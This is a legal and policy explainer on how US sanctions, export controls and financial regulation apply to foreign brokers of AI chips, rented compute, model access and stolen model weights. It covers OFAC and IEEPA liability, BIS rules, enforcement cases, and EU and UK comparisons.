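# Sanctions and Financial Regulation Against Brokers of AI Capabilities Abroad

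## Who brokers AI capabilities, and what rules could reach them?

A broker of AI capabilities is a person or firm that arranges, resells or passes on a capability but is neither its producer nor its final user. The capability can be specialised chips, computing time in a data centre, an account with a company that runs a large model, or a stolen file. Plenty of this business is lawful. Distributors sell servers, cloud companies rent out machines, and firms known as aggregators sell access to many developers' models through one account. The trade is contested when a broker abroad serves a buyer whom a government or a developer has tried to exclude.

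Governments and developers exclude buyers by different means, and the two are often confused. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to hold a licence before they send the most advanced AI chips to China. Developers mostly control access to the models themselves through contracts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that its terms of service prohibit use in certain regions, including China. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, attributes the ban to the US government, which is wrong as a general description. The government did briefly intervene in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign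 access to its model Claude Fable 5, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restriction, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

As of November 2026, no treaty restricting AI capabilities is in force or open for signature. People who discuss this trade often speak of "non-signatory" countries, mostly meaning those that have not adopted the American controls or the similar controls of American allies.

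### Four kinds of broker

**Hardware brokers** buy chips and servers from manufacturers and distributors and sell them to AI companies and data centres in China, or to firms buying on their behalf. The goods physically cross the border, often through a third country that the paperwork lists as the final destination. Payment usually moves by bank wire, which can expose the arrangement because the payer may be a company that appears nowhere in the shipping documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, reviewed three American prosecutions from 2025 in which prosecutors traced payments from China of about $1 million, nearly $4 million and more than $50 million.

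**Compute brokers** rent out processing power to firms that cannot obtain the chips at home. The broker is either a data-centre operator or a middleman who has leased capacity from one. The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer sends data and instructions and receives results over a network. Customs officers therefore have nothing to inspect, and the rental fee looks like any other cloud bill. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that companies headquartered in China have been able to use restricted chips this way, through rented capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. A BIS rule released on 16 November 2026 now restricts large-scale rental of this sort. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the restriction includes rental through an intermediary.

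**Access brokers** sell the use of a developer's model. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations", after the servers outside China that forward a customer's request to the American developer through an account registered abroad and return the answer, so that only text crosses the border. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes account merchants who supply logins to the transfer stations, which in turn sell to software developers, businesses, students, hobbyists and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. Prices can fall to a tenth of the official rate, which suggests that the cheapest sellers are not simply buying at list price and adding a margin. A lawful aggregator forwards requests in much the same way, but Qian distinguishes the two by the aggregator's permission from the developer to resell, whereas a transfer station exists to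 get around a refusal.

These brokers make little effort to hide. One occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district told reporters that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in the business, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan over WeChat or Alipay, the two big Chinese payment apps. Chainalysis surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 also accept cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar). *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) gives both the 80,000 figure in its title and a narrower one of just over 10,800. Both figures count machines and don't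 measure how many people pay for access or how much they spend.

**Brokers of stolen technology** pass on model weights or trade secrets, such as chip designs or training methods. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't cut them off by closing an account. The supplier is an insider or an intruder, the likely buyer is a rival developer or a state, and the stolen material may cross the border as a file on a laptop. Payment can be a job or a stake in a new company. Neither side has reason to advertise, so this trade is far harder for outsiders to observe than the resale of Claude accounts. In one known route, North Korean agents have taken remote technical jobs at American companies under false identities. Shaheen, Connor and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing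 Sanctions Compliance Risks* that such workers may reach trade secrets and source code.

### Distillation

Part of the dispute over access brokers concerns some customers' use of the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An engineer sends many questions to a strong model, records the replies, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities at a fraction of the original cost, and the engineer doesn't need the first model's weights. The model being trained is usually smaller or less capable than the one it learns from, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation legitimate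 and useful, but object to its use on an industrial scale in violation of developers' terms. They allege that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through transfer stations.

It is unclear how much of the brokers' business this accounts for. Qian argues that official warnings wrongly describe the proxies as an instrument of a few laboratories, when most of the demand comes from ordinary people who want a better coding tool. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects of Chinese links rise in the days after an American model launch, but it concedes that the data cannot establish why. Hobbyists eager to try a new model would produce the same increase. The distinction matters for the law because a rule aimed at laboratories that copy models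 would have very different targets from one aimed at everyone who buys a cheap login, even where the same broker serves both.

### Three families of rules

**Sanctions** are prohibitions on dealing with named persons, sectors or countries. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American sanctions. OFAC can place a person on its list of Specially Designated Nationals by administrative decision, without a criminal trial, and most such designations "block" the person. Anyone in the United States who holds the person's property must then freeze and report it, and Americans may not deal with the person without OFAC's permission. Country embargoes are broader. Shaheen and colleagues explain that Americans generally may not provide services to people who ordinarily live in an embargoed jurisdiction, or help someone else to do so. North Korea is under such an embargo. The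 most important fact about sanctions law for this trade is that China is not, so a sale to a Chinese company doesn't violate American sanctions merely because the company is Chinese.

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a firm is also blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or through other companies, even if OFAC has never named the firm. For example, a firm is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

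OFAC can also act against foreigners. A broker abroad who leads an American bank or cloud provider to break a sanctions rule can be liable for causing the violation. OFAC applies strict liability in civil cases, so it need not show that the offender knew whom they were dealing with. Secondary sanctions go further by threatening foreigners with penalties for dealings that otherwise have no link to the sanctioning country. For example, a foreign bank that serves a listed customer can lose access to American banks.

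**Export controls** are licence requirements on goods, software and technology, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The requirements also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, which are the transactions a hardware broker is most likely to make. BIS can still approve a sale that needs a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain AI chips bound for China. According to Morrison Foerster, licences under the new policy carry conditions on renting out remote access to the chips to users in China and several other countries.

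A second BIS instrument, the Entity List, names parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. Listing a company does not freeze its assets or stop a bank from holding its money, although news reports often describe listed companies as "sanctioned". It also does not currently cover a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, a 50 percent rule modelled on OFAC's. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that BIS wanted the rule because some listed companies had formed affiliates to trade under another name. BIS then suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* reports that, just before that year ran out, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce between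 the United States and China.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that a factory made on equipment of American design. The rule applies even if the item contains no American parts and never passes through the United States, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. For AI chips, BIS widened the rule in 2023 to require a licence anywhere in the world when the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). China is under an arms embargo, which is separate from and much narrower than OFAC's country embargoes. So if a broker in Singapore sells Taiwanese-made AI chips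 to the Malaysian branch of a Chinese company, the sale needs an American licence even though no party to it is American.

Controls on models have been more limited. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule extending export controls to the unpublished weights of some closed models (summarised in Hogan Lovells 2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinds it.

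**Financial regulation** applies to the payment. Banks must establish who their customers are and what business they do ("know your customer"). American banks must also file suspicious-activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Morrison Foerster's warning signs for banks include a payer with no evident connection to the goods, and a new company that starts moving large sums just after an export control takes effect. In one of the 2025 prosecutions, the defendants formed their company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question.

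Dollar clearing gives the United States leverage over payments between foreigners. Two banks outside the country that pay each other in dollars usually settle through accounts at American banks, and OFAC's prohibitions cover transactions that only pass through the United States. A yuan payment inside WeChat doesn't pass through such an account. Stablecoins also bypass the banks, but their issuers can freeze them. Shaheen and colleagues note that Tether froze $344 million in coordination with OFAC in April 2026.

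### Which rules reach which broker

The table gives the American position in late November 2026.

| Broker of | Sanctions | Export controls | Financial regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Only if a blocked person or embargoed country is involved | Yes, including many resales abroad | Yes, where payment runs through a bank |
| Rented computing power | Same condition | Partly: conditions on some licences, and the November 2026 rule | Yes, though the bill looks ordinary |
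| Access to a model | Same condition | No general control; one brief restriction in June 2026 | Weak for yuan payments; issuers can freeze stablecoins |
| Stolen technology | Same condition | Controlled chip technology yes; no rule specific to model weights | Weak if no identifiable payment occurs |

The sanctions column could change quickly, because OFAC can add a name whenever it has the legal authority and chooses to use it. The Atlantic Council reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, with sanctions as a possible outcome.

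For now, which rules apply to a buyer can depend on what it is buying. Suppose that a Chinese company on the Entity List, but not on OFAC's list, wholly owns a subsidiary in Singapore that is on neither. OFAC's 50 percent rule does not apply, because OFAC has not blocked the parent. The parent's Entity List restrictions do not extend to the subsidiary while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Exporting advanced AI chips to the subsidiary still requires a licence, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Its access to AI models depends on the developer. According to the Atlantic Council, Google permits use in Singapore on condition that customers do not distil its models, and OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported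 that Anthropic refuses majority-Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. A broker who resold a Claude account to this subsidiary would be circumventing Anthropic's policy, although the subsidiary could buy from Google directly.

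## When is brokering AI capabilities sanctions evasion?

Brokering an AI capability is sanctions evasion only if a sanctions rule already forbids supplying it to the buyer. Usually this means that OFAC has blocked the buyer, by name or through the 50 percent rule, or that the buyer is in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea. A few narrower bans also count. Since September 2024, for example, OFAC has prohibited Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with cloud services for certain business and engineering software. A broker who hides a customer's identity from a developer may be breaking a contract or committing fraud, but is not evading sanctions if OFAC permits dealings with that customer.

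### The offences in IEEPA

Most OFAC programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Because the Act names no targets, the President issues an executive order and OFAC writes regulations to carry it out. A broker breaks the law by violating those regulations. IEEPA's penalty section, *Penalties* in the United States Code (2023), makes it unlawful to "violate, attempt to violate, conspire to violate, or cause a violation" of any such order, regulation or licence.

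A **violation** is the forbidden dealing itself, for example when an American cloud company rents servers to a blocked firm. It can be indirect. The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026), as they stood on 7 August 2026, forbade an American to supply a firm in a third country while knowing, or having reason to know, that the goods or services were meant specifically for Iran. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), a case about car stereos sold to a distributor in Dubai, the federal appeals court in Washington held that OFAC did not have to prove that any of the stereos had arrived in Iran. It was enough that the exporter had reason to know where the distributor sold them.

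An **attempt** covers a deal that fails, for example because customs officers seize the servers. A **conspiracy** is an agreement to commit the violation, so a broker who only introduces the parties and takes a commission can be liable along with the exporter.

The ban on **causing a violation** matters most for brokers abroad, because it applies to people the original prohibition does not bind. Congress added it in 2007, along with a ban on conspiracy. Before that, the penalty section covered only people who violated a rule or tried to.

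The word "evasion" comes from OFAC's regulations, not from the penalty section. The Iran regulations prohibit any transaction that evades or avoids one of their prohibitions, or that has the purpose of doing so, which means there must be a separate prohibition to evade.

The mental state the government must prove depends on whether the case is civil or criminal. OFAC treats civil liability as strict because section 1705 requires only an unlawful act, although what the broker knew affects the size of the penalty. But some prohibitions, such as the rule on third-country sales to Iran, have their own knowledge requirement.

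For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "willfully". Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they didn't know which regulation it broke. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that standard to the Iran regulations in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010). Prosecutors often use concealment to prove knowledge, because people who think a sale is legal rarely invent a customer. That inference is weaker for access brokers. A transfer station hides all its Chinese customers from the developer because the developer's terms exclude them. Hiding them shows that the broker knew about the terms, but prosecutors would need other evidence to show that the broker knew about a sanction.

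The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. The statute sets the fixed amount at $250,000, which OFAC raised for inflation to $377,700 in January 2025. The maximum is therefore $4 million for a $2 million sale of servers and $377,700 for a $200 monthly subscription. OFAC usually settles for far less. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

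The government has ten years to bring a case over an IEEPA violation. The law firm Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) explains that OFAC extended its record-keeping requirement from five years to ten to match this limit. But criminal cases are rare. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, counted 10 prosecutions and 12 convictions under section 1705 in the first half of fiscal year 2026, across all sanctions programmes and kinds of goods.

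### Americans who help a foreign broker

A separate ban on **facilitation** applies only to American persons. Under the Iran regulations, an American person may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreigner's transaction that an American person could not lawfully carry out. American persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

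Suppose a sales manager at an American cloud company receives an enquiry from Tehran, knows the company must refuse it, and passes it to a reseller in Dubai. The manager has broken the rule even if the reseller uses no American equipment, because the eCFR text lists the referral of business opportunities as facilitation. Changing a company's procedures so that a foreign affiliate can take the order without American approval also counts, as does brokering the sale. An American citizen working for a reseller in Singapore is bound by the same rules, so such employees are a legal risk for a foreign broker.

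The foreign subsidiaries of American companies usually fall outside the definition of a U.S. person. But the Iran regulations forbid them from knowingly dealing with Iran in any way that an American could not, and the American parent is liable for the civil penalty.

### How the law reaches a broker with no American presence

A Singaporean company that sells Chinese-made servers to Iran for yuan, using no American staff, parts or banks, does not violate IEEPA. OFAC's jurisdiction depends on some American element in the deal, and foreign brokers most often introduce one by taking payment in dollars.

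OFAC's 2017 settlement with CSE Global, an engineering group in Singapore, is the standard example. Its subsidiary CSE TransTel installed telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran. The work itself did not break American law. But TransTel paid its suppliers, some of them Iranian, from a dollar account at a Singapore bank, and the transfers passed through banks in the United States. OFAC counted 104 transfers worth about $11.1 million, none of which mentioned Iran in the payment details. It held that with each transfer TransTel had caused an export of financial services from the United States to Iran. About two months before the transfers began, both companies had promised their bank in writing that they would not send Iranian business through it. They paid about $12 million to settle.

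CSE settled, so no judge reviewed the theory in that case, but courts did consider it in the prosecutions connected with Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. American agents arrested Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, in Miami in 2016. Prosecutors alleged that he had run Iranian money through front companies so that American banks would process the payments without recognising their origin. Zarrab argued that American sanctions did not apply to a foreigner acting abroad. The trial judge let the case proceed because the indictment alleged that Zarrab had conspired to export services from American banks. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a manager at Halkbank, whom a jury convicted in January 2018.

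The ruling on Atilla's appeal matters as much for brokers as his conviction does. Prosecutors had offered the jury two theories of the sanctions conspiracy, first that the defendants had used American banks to provide services to Iran, and second that they had deceived the Treasury to avoid having secondary sanctions imposed on Halkbank. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction on the first theory and rejected the second. The court reasoned that until the Treasury imposes secondary sanctions on someone, that person has no prohibition to evade. A foreign broker who hides a deal only to stay off the sanctions list therefore does not commit an IEEPA offence by hiding it, although the Treasury may still list the broker once it finds out.

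An American computer service can create the same connection as an American bank. In 2020, SITA, a Geneva-based company that runs communications systems for airlines, paid $7.8 million to settle with OFAC. It had served several airlines that OFAC had blocked, and some of those services relied on American software or on messages passing through equipment in Atlanta. An access broker depends on American infrastructure in much the same way. Each time a customer sends a question through a transfer station, the developer's computers process it and return an answer. If the customer is blocked or in Iran, the broker has caused the developer to export a service to someone it is not allowed to serve, even if the customer pays the broker in yuan or cash.

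That argument has one weak point, which is that a broker can cause a violation only if one occurs. When an American company supplies a firm in a third country, it violates the Iran regulations only if it knows or has reason to know that the service is meant for Iran. A developer that a broker has deceived may have no such reason. The broker could then argue that there was no violation for it to cause.

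OFAC has two good replies. First, the regulation bans all direct and indirect supply to Iran and introduces the third-country rule with the word "including", which suggests that the rule is an example of what the ban covers, not a limit on it. OFAC must have read it this way in the CSE case, where the American banks had no sign that the payments concerned Iran. Second, the ban on evasion covers the broker's own transaction, whatever the developer knew. These replies would probably succeed, but no court appears to have applied them to access to an AI model. The difficulty does not arise with blocked persons, because the ban on providing services to them has no such knowledge requirement.

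Hardware brokers face a more direct rule. The Iran regulations forbid foreigners to re-export American goods, technology or services to Iran if they know or have reason to know the destination and the item needs an export licence under another American rule. Advanced AI chips need one, so a Malaysian dealer who sends American-exported chips to Tehran violates the regulations directly. Model access doesn't generally require an export licence, so OFAC would usually have to pursue an access broker for causing a violation or for evasion. The re-export rule also doesn't cover chips shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan, because they were never exported from the United States, so export controls have to deal with those.

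### Four cases

**Access resold to a blocked person.** In January 2025, OFAC blocked Integrity Technology Group, a cybersecurity company in Beijing, over its part in computer intrusions against American targets. If a reseller in Singapore buys access to an American model and sells it to this company, that is sanctions evasion, because the reseller causes the model's developer to provide a service for a blocked person's benefit. The reseller can face a civil penalty even if nobody there checked the sanctions list, and prosecution if someone there knew the sale was illegal.

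The result is the same if only the 50 percent rule blocks the buyer. The law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes OFAC's $1.53 million settlement in October 2026 with Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment. Extreme had exported to a Russian missile manufacturer that OFAC did not list until 2022 but that was already blocked because a listed state company owned most of it. Nine purchase orders named a different Russian company as the end user, although several gave the manufacturer's email or office address. OFAC considered these violations egregious. A developer that overlooks similar signs in a reseller's account would be in a similar position.

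Developers can be liable for what their resellers do even without such obvious signs. In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC nearly $3 million, mostly over software and related services that reached blocked persons and embargoed places through distributors and resellers. Microsoft often lacked full information about the final customers. The penalty was small for Microsoft, but the case gives American developers a reason to find out who their resellers' customers are. It also shows that OFAC can act against the developer when it can't act against the reseller.

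If the Singaporean reseller instead ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own machines, with no American staff, and took payment in yuan, selling to the same blocked company would not violate IEEPA, because no American would be providing anything. OFAC could respond by blocking the reseller too.

**Access resold to a user in Iran.** An American company may not provide services to Iran, but there is a standing permission for internet communications. OFAC issued it in September 2022 as General License D-2 to help ordinary Iranians get past censorship and surveillance. In May 2024, section 560.540 of the Iran regulations replaced D-2 and incorporated its terms with some changes (OFAC, 2024).

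The permission appears to still be in force after the suspensions of 2026. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), updated on 8 September, lists the licences that the agency suspended that day and on 24 August. They concern education, personal remittances, conferences, sport, academic exchange and aviation, and do not include D-2 or section 560.540.

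It is harder to say whether the permission covers an AI model. It authorises services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and cloud services that support them or anything else the Iran regulations allow. Its examples include messaging, email, social networks, e-learning platforms and automated translation. There is a good argument that a model qualifies when an Iranian uses it to translate messages, but a much weaker one when they use it to write software for an employer. "Chat" is also on the list, but alongside email and video conferencing it most naturally means people talking to each other. The permission also generally excludes services for the Iranian government.

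A broker who sells unrestricted accounts to programmers in Iran is therefore probably causing violations, because the same account can be used for translation and for paid coding, and the broker has no practical way to keep it to the permitted uses. If every use were permitted under the sanctions, there would be no violation by the developer for the broker to cause, even if the developer's own terms excluded Iran. A developer that wants certainty can ask OFAC for an individual licence, but National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) reports that since 10 September OFAC has presumed that it will refuse Iran-related applications.

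OFAC is enforcing the Iranian rules on services. On the day it announced that presumption, it also announced that an individual would pay $1,427,230 to settle a case that included management advice to a leading Iranian software company. Brokers can also be blacklisted without evading sanctions. According to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), OFAC extended one of its Iranian sanctions orders to the technology sector on 24 August. It can now blacklist foreigners who operate in that sector or knowingly take part in certain significant transactions connected with it. A reseller in Dubai who supplies an Iranian technology company with a Chinese model could be blacklisted without violating any American prohibition.

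**Access resold to an unsanctioned Chinese laboratory.** If OFAC has not blocked the laboratory, or enough of its owners for the laboratory to be blocked too, and the only obstacle is the developer's refusal to serve companies in China, the broker's sale isn't sanctions evasion. The sale breaks the developer's terms, and prosecutors may consider fraud charges if the broker lied to open accounts, but those charges depend on different facts and statutes.

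Some American lists and orders restrict dealings with China without forbidding the sale of model access to Chinese companies. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has been on an OFAC list since 2021, but that list only restricts Americans from investing in its securities. The government has also used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies and the transfer of bulk personal data to China.

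The brief restriction on Anthropic in June 2026 was a different kind of exception. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) describes a decision that stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to people who were not American nationals. A broker who supplied them with those models during that period would have had to answer for breaching a government restriction as well as a contract. But the relevant law would have been export control rather than sanctions. This affects the broker's exposure, because an export-control restriction on one developer's models does not freeze a buyer's assets or bar other dealings with the buyer.

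**Access for a Singapore subsidiary of a company on the Pentagon's list.** Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to list companies it considers Chinese military companies. Legally, listing mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing. Listing does not block the companies or stop other Americans from selling to them.

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of three blacklisted companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of that report, describes the sales as legal and notes that Washington has tried to control access to individual advanced models without banning blacklisted companies from using American AI generally. If a direct sale to the subsidiary is lawful, a broker who arranges the same sale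 does not evade sanctions. The lack of a general American rule requiring a licence for access to the models is enough to explain why the sales were legal. The News' *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* instead says they were legal because export controls target entities and locations, not technology, which is too broad because the controls on AI chips do target technology.

The companies can still refuse such sales. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users' access to its programming interface in June over suspected distillation, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. If a broker restored that access under another name, OpenAI would have a complaint against the broker, but OFAC would not. If OFAC blocked one of the parent companies, the 50 percent rule would immediately extend the block to a majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore, and the same sale would become a violation.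 Alibaba sued in June to be removed from the Pentagon's list, but winning would not change its position under OFAC's rules, because OFAC has not blocked it.

### Possible defences

The most promising defence for some AI transactions is IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials". The President may not use the Act to regulate their import or export, directly or indirectly, whatever the format and whether or not anyone pays. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds.

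Two judges read this exemption broadly in 2020, when the Trump administration used IEEPA to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked a ban on downloading the app in September and the remaining restrictions in December. In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the restrictions in October in a suit by three users. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not the videos. Both judges answered that the restrictions would still regulate the exchange of videos, at least indirectly, which the exemption does not allow. These were preliminary rulings from trial courts, and President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021 before an appeals court decided the question.

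An access broker would argue that a model's answers are text and therefore exempt as information. But under OFAC's regulations, the exemption does not cover material that is "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. A model's answer does not exist when the customer pays or even when the customer asks the question. Access to a model is therefore more like a commissioned report, which OFAC can regulate, than a book. The regulations do allow prepaid subscriptions, but only to widely circulated magazines and other periodicals. The TikTok cases also differ on their facts, because TikTok carried videos that users had made for one another, while an AI developer performs work to a customer's order.

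A court might not accept OFAC's limit. The words "fully created" appear in the regulation but not in the statute, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency merely because its reading of an ambiguous statute is reasonable. But the broker would still have to persuade the court that computing to order is exporting information rather than providing a service.

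Published model weights fit the exemption much better. They are a finished file that anyone can download, and published software is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rules that control exports. OFAC's version of the exemption does not protect transactions incident to exporting software that is subject to those rules. Stolen weights are also finished, but they are unpublished, so a broker selling them for the thief would probably lose the exemption. A completed set of model answers on a disk, such as one already collected for distillation, is the hardest case for OFAC because it existed before the sale and consists of text. A broker who sold it to a blocked laboratory would have a serious argument that IEEPA did not forbid the sale, even though selling the laboratory live access to the same model would be a violation.

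The August text used here also needs checking against later amendments. National Law Review reports that OFAC revised a definition and an exemption in the Iran regulations, effective 30 September 2026.

A broker might also rely on *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin. OFAC had blocked the programs under IEEPA, which allows it to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that some of the programs were not property because their creators had permanently given up the power to alter them, and nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

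*Van Loon* gives most AI brokers little help. A developer owns its hosted model, can change it and can close a customer's account. The eCFR text's definition of property also includes services and contracts of any kind. Openly published weights are closer to the Tornado Cash programs, because nobody can recall the copies. If OFAC tried to add such a model to its sanctions list, *Van Loon* would be a useful precedent for challenging the listing, although the publisher may still hold copyright, whereas Tornado Cash's creators kept no control over their programs. But a broker's legal risk comes from whom it deals with. A broker who runs an open model for a blocked customer provides that customer with a service, even if nobody owns or controls the underlying code.

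In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. A broker could cite the case to argue that courts should not read large new powers into IEEPA's old words. That argument fails against ordinary sanctions because IEEPA expressly lets the President block property and prohibit transactions in it, whereas it does not mention tariffs. The decision would be more useful against a novel measure, such as using IEEPA to charge foreigners a fee for access to American models.

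A defendant in the first civil case about model access might do better with the more modest argument that OFAC gave no fair warning. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas threw out a $2 million penalty against ExxonMobil over contracts that a personally sanctioned executive had signed for a Russian state company, because OFAC had not made clear that its rules covered such contracts. A seller who relied on the communications licence to supply Iranians with an AI translation tool could make a similar argument. The argument would not help someone who knowingly sold accounts to a blocked company, because OFAC's ban on serving blocked persons is not new or obscure.

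### The EU and the United Kingdom

EU law treats evasion similarly but applies less broadly outside its territory. An April 2024 directive gave member states until 20 May 2025 to criminalize intentional violations of EU sanctions. Circumvention under the directive includes giving false information to conceal that a sanctioned person is the real owner or beneficiary of funds or other assets. For violations involving military or dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), serious negligence is enough. This could apply to a hardware broker who ignores evidence that servers are headed for a banned destination.

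EU rules also address this trade more directly than OFAC's do. The EU's nineteenth sanctions package against Russia, adopted in October 2025, banned the supply of certain AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. A German reseller who disguises a Russian customer to provide such a service is therefore evading sanctions, even if the customer is not on a sanctions list.

In the United Kingdom, regulations under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 generally make it an offence to intentionally take part in activities knowing that their object or effect is to circumvent a prohibition. Since June 2022 the Treasury has been able to impose civil penalties for breaches of financial sanctions without proving knowledge or suspicion, which brings British practice closer to OFAC's. But a British asset freeze extends to any company that a listed person controls or owns by more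 than half, whereas OFAC's 50 percent rule considers only ownership. A British freeze would therefore cover a laboratory in which a listed investor owns 30 percent but appoints most of the board, while OFAC's rule would not automatically block it.

EU and British sanctions apply mainly to conduct on their own territory and to their own nationals and companies abroad. Neither the EU nor Britain has made wide use of an offence like causing a violation. The British Treasury regards clearing a payment in the United Kingdom as a possible link to British law, but far fewer payments between foreigners pass through London in sterling than through New York in dollars. A broker in Dubai who sells an American model to a blocked customer is therefore much more exposed to OFAC than they would be to the French authorities for selling the same customer a French model, unless they are French or do part of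 the work in the EU.

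## Is renting out computing power or selling model access an export?

American export controls apply to items, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind BIS's rules, defines as commodities, software and technology. BIS can require a licence to send an item abroad or pass it on there. A chip is plainly an item, but an hour of computing time on one, or an answer from a model, may not be. If they aren't items, a broker in Kuala Lumpur who rents a Chinese company time on a thousand chips, or sells it a login to a model, has not exported anything.

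BIS held roughly that view of rented computing for more than fifteen years. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed a similar power over model access and restricted one developer, then lifted the restriction within three weeks.

### The older advice on cloud computing

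BIS set out its position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. It advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside its regulations because the company did not ship or transmit any item to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. By the same reasoning, letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither the program nor its source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

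The advice didn't cover everything a cloud company might do. Sending the customer a program to install is an export of software. A separate rule bars Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence services, whether with goods or services.

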